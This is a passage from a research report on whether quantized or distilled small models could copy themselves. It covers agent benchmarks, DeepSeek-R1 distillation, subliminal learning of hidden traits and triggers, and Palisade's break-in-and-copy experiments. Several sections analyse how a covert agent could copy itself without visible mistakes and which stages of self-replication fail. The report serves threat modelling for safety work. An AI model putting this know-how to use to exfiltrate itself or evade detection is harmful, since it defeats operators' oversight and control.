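That episode ended because τ²-bench allows only ten failed tool calls, a limit that Jang and colleagues call the error budget. Most episodes stay within it. Gemma-4-31B averaged 1.45 failed calls per episode at 16 bits and 3.64 at 4 bits, so it could usually still finish despite the higher error rate. After at least one failed call, it completed the task 55% of the time at either precision, so quantization had not made it worse at recovering from errors.

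To see what the budget was hiding, Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores under stricter limits. For a limit of *K* errors,

*S*(*K*) = episodes that succeeded with at most *K* failed calls ÷ all episodes

The 4-bit version of Gemma-4-31B trailed the 16-bit version by 1.3 points with ten errors allowed, 7.5 points with five, and 16.7 points with two. Tightening the limit from ten errors to two lowered the 16-bit agent's score by about 10 points and the 4-bit agent's by about 25. In the other nine combinations, the gap never widened by more than 0.2 points.

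This is good evidence that a lenient test can hide damage, but only one model in one setting showed a large effect. The stricter scores also come from existing logs, not new runs, so the agents could not act more carefully in response to a tighter limit. Part of the damage occurred in episodes the agent would have lost anyway. The number of episodes that used up the whole budget rose from 5 to 46, and all 46 scored zero, yet the overall score barely moved.

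### Why most models were unharmed

Jang and colleagues explain the difference between models by how close their decisions were before quantization. When a model chooses its next token, it gives every candidate a numerical score, called a logit. Suppose the correct token leads its strongest rival by a margin *m*. Rounding the weights shifts the scores slightly, so the margin becomes

*m*′ = *m* + *η*

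where *η* is small and about as likely to be positive as negative. If the correct token leads by 5 and the shift is 0.5, the choice stays the same. If it leads by 0.2, the rival may win. Quantization should therefore mostly affect close decisions, which are also the ones that a model sometimes gets wrong at full precision.

On this account, a quantized model should repeat its old mistakes more often and make few new ones. Gemma-4-31B fit this pattern. Its invalid calls rose from 649 to 1,646 after quantization, but only 3 of the 1,646 named a tool the 16-bit version had never tried to call. Qwen-3.6-27B had made just 9 invalid calls at 16 bits, so quantization had few existing errors to amplify.

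This account does not explain why the mixture-of-experts Gemma's error rate rose only from 19.3% at 16 bits to 23.1% at four bits, since its sibling started at nearly the same rate. A high error rate before quantization is thus a warning sign, but it does not predict how much worse the model will become. The logs also lacked the token probabilities needed to test the account directly. The Gemma models used a group size of 32 and the Qwen models used 128, but smaller groups normally lose less accuracy, so this difference is very unlikely to be why Gemma did worse.

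Jang and colleagues removed most of the damage by changing the harness to check every tool call and ask the model to correct invalid ones. Gemma-4-31B's rate of invalid calls at 4 bits fell from 38.3% to 2.9%, and its score rose to 71.3%, higher than the 16-bit version had scored without the check. How much quantization harms an agent therefore depends partly on the software around it.

### The same scores by different routes

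Two studies from November 2026 tested quantized agents on programming and security work, which resembles installing software on an unfamiliar machine more than customer service does.

Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four coding models 115 competition problems, three times each, and let them run and revise their programs. They quantized every model to 4 bits with both AWQ and GPTQ, which made the files about 3.4 times smaller. No model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. But even the best model solved only 14% of the problems at 16 bits, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss. That model fell to 11% with AWQ, a drop of borderline statistical significance.

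How the models reached their answers changed more clearly. At 16 bits, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 17 problems without testing its program and 10 after at least one test run. With AWQ, it solved nearly as many, 25, but needed feedback from test runs for all of them. This matches the customer service results, where the chance to try again made up for less reliable first attempts.

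Quantization made no visible difference to how often Qwen agents succeeded on security tasks. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) asked the agents to reproduce known bugs in an isolated test environment. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 18 of 30 runs at full precision (54 GB), 17 at 27 GB and 19 at 14 GB. The newer Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B each succeeded in 21 runs at full precision, so within this range, choosing a newer model mattered more than keeping all 16 bits.

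Quantization can even help an agent that has a deadline, because a smaller model often runs faster. On the four hardest tasks, the 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 8 of 12 runs and the 16-bit version in 4. Seven of the 16-bit runs hit the two-hour time limit. On the six easier tasks, however, the 8-bit version succeeded in 13 of 18 runs, compared with 17 for the 16-bit version. García-Carrasco and colleagues traced part of that loss to missing time limits on commands. On one task, the 16-bit agent set limits on many of its test commands, but the 8-bit agent set none and, in two of its three runs, got stuck on a command that never finished. They suspect that quantization impairs such defensive habits before it impairs reasoning, though there are too few runs to establish this. Both versions succeeded in 21 of 30 runs overall, so the total doesn't show this possible weakness.

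The evidence on recovery from faults is less consistent. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, made a tool fail once and then work again, and compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a Llama and an older Qwen model. Each version attempted 20 tasks under five sets of instructions. On tasks that both Qwen versions could do without faults, the 8-bit version recovered 50 percentage points less often than the 4-bit version under one set of instructions, and 35 points more often under another. The results also depended on the scoring rules. Under one set of instructions, 8-bit Llama led the 4-bit version by 28 points over all 20 tasks, but it often submitted an unevaluated sum instead of a final number. When Hu stopped accepting such answers, it trailed by 15 points. With so few tasks the exact figures mean little, but they do show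 that 8-bit models don't always recover better than 4-bit ones.

### Where performance collapses

The results agree much better below 4 bits. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested three Polish language models on 67 tasks, most of which required several tool calls in the right order. User requests were in Polish, while the tools had English names. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed at four of the six precisions.

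| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 80.6% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 44.8% | 50.7% | 46.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 19.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 1.5% |

All three models collapsed between 3 and 2 bits. Above that point, scores varied without a clear trend, and the 11B model's dip at 4 bits was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Prejzner sampled the 8-bit 11B model's output with some randomness, three runs completed 8, 49 and 48 tasks, so a single run can be misleading. An early scoring error had placed the collapse between 4 and 3 bits because it marked correct answers wrong if the model had rounded an intermediate result.

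The example group of four weights shows how little precision 2 bits allow. With the same simple scheme, 3 bits allow the integers from −3 to 3, and 2 bits allow only −1, 0 and 1. The spacing between neighbouring values grows from 0.057 at 4 bits to 0.133 at 3 bits and 0.40 at 2 bits. At 2 bits, the weights 0.12, −0.40, 0.33 and 0.05 become 0, −0.40, 0.40 and 0. Practical 2-bit formats are less crude, but they have the same shortage of values.

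A collapsed agent can still look like it is working. Hu had to exclude a 2-bit Llama model because it completed too few tasks even when nothing went wrong. In 102 of 120 episodes, it still wrote correctly formatted tool calls, usually repeating the same one until it ran out of steps. In 37 of its 64 failures, the 2-bit Bielik-11B instead gave a final answer immediately, without calling any tool, and nearly all those answers contained invented information.

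Models quantized to 3 bits appear usable but fragile. In an exploratory test, Hu found that a 3-bit Llama model recovered from 78% of temporary faults under one set of instructions and from none under another. In nearly all the failures under the second, it reported a temporary fault as permanent and gave up. Counathe and colleagues found losses of 9 to 20 points at 3 bits, even with good methods, and 2 to 4 points at 4 bits.

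In practice, an agent therefore needs about 3 bits with ordinary methods, and 4 bits is safer. Training can lower this minimum, since QUASAR recovered half the original score at 2 bits, but nobody has yet shown a capable agent at that precision in these tests. Going from 16 to 3 bits shrinks a model by a factor of about five, but a model that its developer already released at 4 bits can shrink by only about another quarter.

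Anyone who needs a still smaller file would probably do better with a smaller model than with heavier quantization. In the Polish results, two models of about the same file size allow a rough comparison. Bielik-Minitron-7B, a distilled descendant of the 11B family, has 7.35 billion parameters, which take up about 2.8 GB at 3 bits. Bielik-11B has 11.04 billion, which take up the same space at 2 bits. The 7B model completed 46.3% of the tasks and the 11B model 4.5%, so distillation used the space much better here than extreme quantization did. The number of weights separately limits how much knowledge a model can hold.

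### When one mistake can expose the agent

None of these studies tested self-copying, so any conclusions about it are inferences. Four-bit quantization would probably do little to hinder an agent that can retry without limit. The models that lost the least performance are Qwen models of about the size that can already run on a single consumer graphics card, and it would be too optimistic to assume in a threat model that their 4-bit versions are much less capable.

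A covert agent may not be able to retry freely. A failed login or an interrupted transfer of several gigabytes can alert the owner of a machine, so the relevant figure is the chance of finishing without a visible mistake. If each action goes wrong with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through *n* actions without an error is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

Qwen-3.5-27B shows how much a small change in *e* can matter. Its telecom score did not change significantly at 4 bits, but its rate of invalid calls rose from 0.26% to 1.21%. At those rates, its chance of making no error over 100 actions would fall from 77% at 16 bits to 30% at 4 bits. For Qwen-3.6-27B, the chance would fall only from 68% to 62%, and the difference in invalid-call rates was not significant. Two models of the same size from successive generations could therefore differ greatly in how much stealth they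 lose to quantization.

This calculation is only illustrative, because errors often come in runs, as when Gemma repeated the same failed call, so more attempts would be free of errors than the formula suggests. An invalid tool call also fails inside the harness, where nobody else on the network can see it. The mistakes that would expose an agent are different, such as valid commands that a careful intruder would not give. A harness can't catch these as easily as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and these studies did not measure how often quantized models make them. If Jang and colleagues are right that quantization amplifies existing weaknesses, their rate depends on how often the 16-bit model makes them. The poor judgement that METR found in Anthropic's best internal models suggests that such mistakes are common even before quantization.

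RepliBench's pass@10 measure, which allows ten attempts, may hide quantization's effect on reliability. If quantization cut an agent's success rate per attempt from 50% to 30%, its pass@10 would fall only from 99.9% to 97.2%, but considerably more attempts would fail, and someone might notice those failures.

The damage from quantization would not build up from one copy to the next, because the weights are rounded once and the 4-bit file is then copied exactly. But every copy would have the same weaknesses, so a mistake that exposed one copy could help defenders find the others.

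## What distillation kept in the small versions of DeepSeek-R1

With ordinary methods, quantization stops working somewhere below 3 bits per weight. An agent that needs a still smaller file needs a model with fewer weights, and distillation can give such a model some of a larger model's ability. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek also released six student models distilled from it, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. At 4 bits, R1's weights take up 336 GB, while the 32B student's take up 16 GB and fit on a good gaming graphics card.

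### Three ways to train a student

The oldest form of distillation trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every token in its vocabulary when choosing the next one. If the teacher gives token *k* the score, or logit, *s*ₖ, the token's probability is

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ ÷ *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ ÷ *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is a setting known as the temperature. At a temperature of 1, three tokens with scores of 5, 3 and 1 have probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the student can learn more from how the teacher ranks the less likely tokens. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives the example of an image classifier. If the teacher finds several labels likely, the picture probably lies near the boundary between them, which a student could not learn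 from the correct label alone.

The student usually learns from the correct answers as well:

loss = (1 − *a*) × *H*(correct answer, student) + *a* × *T*² × *H*(teacher, student)

*H* is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives a low probability to what it should predict, and *a* sets the balance between the two targets. Both models use temperature *T* when the student is compared with the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, adds the factor *T*² because a higher temperature weakens the teacher's training signal by about that factor. Hinton and his co-authors kept the correct answers as a target because a small model usually can't match its teacher exactly, and it helps if its errors are in the direction of the correct answer.

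Matching probabilities requires the teacher's scores. Anyone who holds the weights can compute them, but a commercial interface does not normally return them in full. Training on the teacher's written answers requires only text. The student learns to predict each token of an answer from the question and the tokens before it, as models do with any other text:

loss = −Σₙ log *p*(tokenₙ | question and earlier tokens)

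This method takes little compute because the teacher model generates each answer only once. But the student is trained only on the teacher's text, so when it later makes a mistake of its own, it has to continue from a point its training never covered.

*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, deals with this by having the student write the answers and the teacher grade them. As set out in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the loss for an answer of *N* tokens is

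loss = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σₙ *D*(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)

averaged over many questions. Both models predict the next token of the text that the student has written so far, and *D* measures how far apart their predictions are. The student therefore learns what the teacher would do next even after a wrong turn. This should suit agents, because an agent's mistakes change the situation it has to deal with next. But the teacher has to keep running throughout the training, and the full method again needs its probabilities. In a cruder version, the teacher just gives each answer a mark, which it can do through a text interface.

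### What the students kept

DeepSeek chose a distillation method that takes little compute. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it trained every student on the same 800,000 written samples, going through them two or three times. Four of the students began as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two as Meta's Llama models, so they already had language, facts and programming ability from their earlier training.

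The scores in the table are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating. AIME and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench and Codeforces use problems from programming contests. The file sizes come from the size formula. 4-bit versions might score a few points lower.

| Model | Size at 4 bits | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
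|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 336 GB | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Llama student, 70B | 35 GB | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 16 GB | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 7 GB | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Llama student, 8B | 4 GB | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 3.5 GB | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
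| Qwen student, 1.5B | 0.75 GB | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |

The 32B student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and kept between 87% and 97% of its score on the four tests scored as percentages. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500, but only 36% on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench. R1 almost reached the maximum on MATH-500, and easy tests like this understate the gap between small models and their teachers.

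The starting model probably explains why two of the larger students did worse on AIME than smaller ones. The 70B student, which came from Llama, did slightly worse than the 32B student, which came from Qwen. The 8B Llama student also did worse than the 7B Qwen student.

DeepSeek also had each student answer every AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised the 7B student's score from 55.5% to 83.3%, level with the 32B student under the same procedure and higher than R1 scored on single attempts. So the 7B model could find the right answer to many of the problems it missed on single attempts, but not reliably. An agent can use this method when reasoning privately, but it can't try 64 different commands on someone else's machine and keep the most common one.

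### Imitation compared with trial and error

DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained the 32B Qwen base model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, so the model made over five million attempts.

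| 32B Qwen model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Even smaller models had more trouble learning to reason without distillation. In early experiments with a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek found no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7B model specialised in mathematics did better, reaching 22.3%. The distilled 7B student scored 55.5%, though it started from a newer version of the same specialised series. Small models can apparently use a kind of reasoning that they struggle to develop on their own.

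Reinforcement learning may be able to do more with a 32B model than a single run shows, and the comparison leaves out the cost of making the teacher. DeepSeek priced R1's training at $294,000 in GPU time, including $10,000 to create the fine-tuning data but excluding the earlier training of the model it started from. Once a strong teacher exists, someone else can bring a small model much of the way to its level for far less than the teacher cost. DeepSeek adds that going beyond the teacher may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, so distillation works only for abilities that some larger model already has.

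### Mathematics scores and agent work

All five tests pose self-contained problems that did not require a student to use tools. R1 was a poor teacher of tool use. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 could not use search engines or calculators and was weak at producing the structured output that a harness needs. DeepSeek had also applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering, because evaluations took too long to run.

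R1's results show that a mathematics score is a poor guide to performance on longer work. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, compared with 16.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real bugs in open-source projects, Claude was slightly ahead, with 50.8% to R1's 49.2%. R1's 1.5B student also beat Claude on AIME, but its LiveCodeBench score was less than half of Claude's. Writing in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) even claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They consider the newer open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for, but those are large models.

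Small models have since become much better agents. A model ranking by the blog Intelligibberish (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 77.2% for Qwen3.6-27B and 73.4% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Both run on one gaming card at 4 bits, and the 35B model, a mixture of experts, is about three times as fast. R1 scored 49.2% with 25 times as many parameters as the 27B model, though DeepSeek used a simpler harness, which may explain part of the gap. Qwen3.6-27B also did well in customer-service tests by Jang and colleagues, completing 96% of the telecom tasks.

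Self-copying is still much harder than fixing bugs for a model of this size. The newer 35B Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested produced a working copy in 4 of 31 attempts. A bug-fixing test gives the agent one problem in a project that is already set up, while a self-copying agent has to succeed at a series of stages on a machine it has never seen. If a task has ten stages, an agent that succeeds at each stage 90% of the time finishes 35% of its attempts, and one that succeeds 80% of the time finishes 11%. A student that trails its teacher by ten percentage points on short tasks could therefore finish a long one about a third as often.

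### How quickly small models catch up

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a model running on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, a 32B model from LG, scored 74% in July 2025. Epoch AI warned that the practical lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise for particular benchmarks.

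The November 2026 list of studies in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* contains no newer estimate for gaming cards, but it has newer figures for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on a general index of capability, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model that fits on one gaming card can't be ahead of the best open-weight model overall, so its lag in cybersecurity must be at least as long. The cybersecurity lag is more relevant to self-copying than the lag on the general index, at least for an agent that has to break into its hosts.

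Another way to measure the trend is to ask how many parameters a given level of ability requires. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) compares each model with a series of reference models and defines

capability density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model has

A 10B model that performs like a 30B reference model has a density of 3. The study found that the density of the best models doubled about every three months, and a later version of the estimate put the figure at three and a half. If that continued, the number of parameters needed for a fixed level of ability after *t* months would be

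*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × 2^(−*t* ÷ 3.5)

The formula predicts that a 27B model will match R1, which has 671 billion parameters, after 16 months, in May 2026. Qwen3.6-27B was available by then and had scored well above R1 on SWE-bench Verified, so on this test progress was faster than predicted. For a model with 5 trillion parameters, the formula gives 26 months. That is a long extrapolation from a trend measured on much smaller models, and Zhou and Freeman's forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 also requires rapid progress to continue.

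Distillation is only one cause of this progress. Tsinghua University, where researchers developed the densing law, attributes rising density to better architectures, training algorithms and data processing. The cause makes little difference to threat models, because a small capable model is equally easy to copy however its developer made it. The cause matters more for policy, since blocking distillation would slow the trend without ending it.

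### Facts take up space

The densing law does not seem to apply to factual knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year in which an obscure institution was founded. If the law held for this knowledge, models of a given size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month on these questions. Across 100 open-weight models, Li found a gain of 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

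How much a model knew depended on its size instead. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number active per token.

Li explains this with estimates of how much information a parameter can hold. One group of researchers measured about 2 bits and another about 3.6. If a model has *N* parameters that hold *c* bits each, and an average fact takes *b* bits, then

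number of facts ≤ *c* × *N* ÷ *b*

Storing a founding year takes about 9 bits, because a model can narrow it to some 500 plausible years. At 2 bits per parameter, a 27B model can hold at most 6.75 GB of facts and a 5-trillion-parameter model 1.25 TB. At 3.6 bits, the limits are about 12 GB and 2.25 TB. Real models hold less because they also use their weights for language and reasoning. Even a perfect distillation method could not fit everything a frontier model knows into a student model with 1/185 of its parameters.

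The same reasoning limits quantization. A 27B model stored at 2 bits per weight is a 6.75 GB file, and no file can hold more information than its size. If the original held 12 GB of facts, rounding it to 2 bits would destroy almost half of them, whatever the method. Few models are likely to hold that much, so this limit doesn't predict how much information quantization loses in practice.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, illustrates the difference between skill and knowledge. In DeepSeek's comparison, it scored 63.6% on AIME, while GPT-4o scored only 9.3%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, o1-mini scored 7.0% and GPT-4o 38.2%. A self-copying agent with the same profile might reason well about an installation error but fail to recall which driver version fixes it. With an internet connection it could look that up, so missing facts are a weaker obstacle than missing skills. Still,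 looking things up takes time, uses context, and adds network traffic that someone could notice.

### Is a student a copy of its teacher?

The small models distilled from R1 are successors, not copies, under the definitions used for self-copying. Li found that an outside observer can detect the difference, because models that share weights tend to give the same wrong answers about rare facts, while independently trained models do not.

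A student might still inherit its teacher's inclinations, which would matter if a misaligned model trained its own successor. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that students can pick up even habits that are not visible in the teacher's answers, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed everything except the numbers and trained a student on them. The student then began to name owls as its favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for instance, when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

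The original explanation was that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways. If a small change to those weights made the teacher both prefer owls and write slightly different numbers, then training the student to write the same numbers changes its weights in a similar way, so it also comes to prefer owls. Later evidence partly supports this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), by Camila Blank and colleagues, tested three animal preferences between an OLMo and a Qwen model and found no transfer in either direction.

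Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and control students on sequences from teachers without one. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded every control's, and the typical gain when it did.

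| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A smaller student can't have the same starting weights as its teacher unless engineers make it by cutting pieces out of the larger model, so the strongest form of subliminal transfer is unavailable to most distilled students. A quantized copy already has the teacher's weights in rounded form, so nothing has to be transferred through training.

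Whether hidden traits pass to a student also depends on the training method. When Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The text never mentioned bears, but the student was still trained on the probability the teacher assigned to the word. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer. A company that distils its own large model this way is therefore more likely to pass on hidden traits than an outsider who trains on written answers. R1's students were unlikely to acquire such traits because they learned from text and came from other model families.

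Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. It also depended on the exact context. In one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training, and in 13% without them. Tang and colleagues later found transfer when training all the weights, though in a very small model.

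Most of this work concerns animals, but Dubiński and colleagues tested traits more relevant to rogue agents. They induced a Qwen teacher to cheat at computer chess by tampering with the game, then trained a student from the same base model on number sequences the teacher generated. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. In another experiment, a student partly acquired a hidden trigger, answering in French on 23.5% of prompts containing a woman's name and none containing a man's name. Skills transferred less completely. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while its teacher scored 95.2%.

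An inclination to self-copy might spread in the same way between models with a common base, but none of these studies tested for such an inclination. A frontier model that trained a small successor from a different base could not be sure the successor would share its aims unless it put them in the training text, where people could read them.

### Ability that leaves as text

DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model and published the results. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of its terms of service.

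| Company | Exchanges | What it mainly sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for other answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, control of computers |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

R1 could not have passed on skills in tool use and agentic work to the models distilled from it. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to grade answers that another model could then learn from, which matches the cruder form of on-policy distillation. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

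Anthropic competes with these companies and identified them largely from data that outsiders can't examine. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic says the companies' progress depends significantly on abilities taken from American models, but the number of exchanges does not measure how much any model improved. The R1 results make a large effect plausible, since 800,000 samples were enough to greatly improve six models and MiniMax allegedly collected 16 times as many exchanges. DeepSeek's alleged total, however, is less than a fifth of those 800,000 samples.

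Anthropic also expects models made this way to lack Claude's safeguards. This is a prediction rather than a test result, but it is reasonable because a student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data contains refusals, and a company collecting coding answers has little reason to include them.

Some of this transfer is unplanned. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic text to the final phase of training for R1's base model, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

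Distilling a model can take much less data than copying its weights. R1's 800,000 samples would have come to 105 GB even if every one had filled the limit of 32,768 tokens, at about four bytes per token. R1's weights at 16 bits take up 1.3 TB. A company that caps outgoing data to protect its weights still has to let answers through, so it has to look for suspicious patterns in what customers ask. An agent might in principle leave a company through its answers, but in all the cases described here, people chose the data and ran the training.

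## Palisade's chain of copies across single-GPU servers

Benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of whether a small model could copy itself. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade published a direct test in which AI agents had to break into a server and leave a working model running on it. Earlier experiments had given the agent access to the machine that would receive the copy.

### The test

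Most runs used two containers, which are sealed-off environments that behave like separate computers, on a single GPU server. One held the agent with its harness and a set of model files. The other, the target, ran one of four small web applications that the researchers had built. Each application had a different deliberate security flaw, of a kind common on real websites. The agent received the target's address but had to find the flaw itself, and no human helped it after the first instruction.

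Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones in each run. The first four cover the break-in: finding the application, obtaining login details, logging in and gaining full control of the target. The other four cover the copying: finding the model's files, getting the weights onto the target, starting the inference software and getting an answer from the new model. A run counted as a success once the copy answered requests, whether or not it could then attack another machine.

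The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures would lower the rate from 19% to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which refused 77 of 124 times; from 33% to 15% for GPT-5.4, which refused 46 of 82 times; and from 33% to 27% for Qwen3.6-27B, which refused 11 of 59 times. Leaving refusals out makes sense in a test of capability, especially for open-weight models, because anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. But the published rates don't measure how often a model would comply if someone asked it to copy itself. Refusals also depended on details of the task. The 122B model never refused in 114 runs against the second target but refused 327 of 421 times at the next stage, which Air and colleagues attribute to the target's name.

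### Where the attempts failed

The table shows how many runs reached the main milestones on the first target. The four Qwen models copied their own weights. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 48 | 47 | 31 | 25 | 36 | 36 |
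| Gained full control | 28 | 30 | 25 | 9 | 35 | 34 |
| Found the model files | 27 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 35 | 34 |
| Got the weights onto the target | 27 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 35 | 29 |
| Started the inference software | 16 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 34 | 12 |
| Copy answered requests | **16** | **9** | **4** | **0** | **29** | **12** |
| Success rate | 33% | 19% | 13% | 0% | 81% | 33% |

Comparing the two 35B models shows what a newer generation added at the same size. The newer model copied itself in four runs and the older one in none, but this is weak evidence, because if the models were equally capable, all four successes would still come from the newer one about one time in twelve. The break-in results are more convincing, since the newer model gained full control of the target in 25 of 31 runs and the older one in 9 of 25, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. A limit on parameter count that kept the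 older model from copying itself would therefore not have stopped its successor.

The largest Qwen model, with 122B parameters, did worse than the 27B model (9 of 47 versus 16 of 48), but the difference is not statistically significant and doesn't show that size hurts performance. The 27B model also belongs to a newer generation and used a different harness. It takes less storage, but it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, while the 122B mixture-of-experts model uses about 10 billion.

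The 122B model fell behind the 27B model mostly because it often failed to launch a second agent to do the copying, a step that does not depend on file size. It gained control of the target slightly more often than the 27B model did, but the agent that broke in then launched the second agent in only 15 of 30 runs, compared with 27 of 28 for the 27B model.

File size did not stop Opus 4.6 either. It copied the 119 GB of weights to the target in all 35 runs in which it had gained control. However, both containers were on the same server, so the weights never crossed an outside network. These runs therefore provide little evidence about how long a transfer between two companies or two homes would take, or how visible it would be.

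For several models, the hardest step was getting the copy to run once the weights had arrived. The 27B model failed to start the inference software in 11 of 27 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 17 of 29. Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, started it in 26 runs but got an answer from the copy in only 6. A smaller file does little to make installation easier, and these results support 爱范儿's view that installation is the most underrated part of self-copying.

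### The precision of the copied models

Air and colleagues do not state the precision at which they ran their models. The 122B model's file size suggests 8 bits, and a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B NVFP4 Quantized for DGX Spark*, supports this. The post lists the model at 234 GB before quantization, about twice the size of Palisade's copy, and at about 75 GB at 4 bits.

The precision of the smaller models is less certain. *Qwen3.5 35B A3B*, a set-up guide for vLLM, the inference software that the agents installed, lists two H100s for that model at 16 bits and one at 8 bits. Palisade ran both 35B models on a single 80 GB A100. The 16-bit weights would take up 70 GB and leave little room for context, so 8 bits is more likely. Qwen3.6-27B needs 54 GB at 16 bits and about 71 GB with its full context, so it could have run on the same GPU without quantization.

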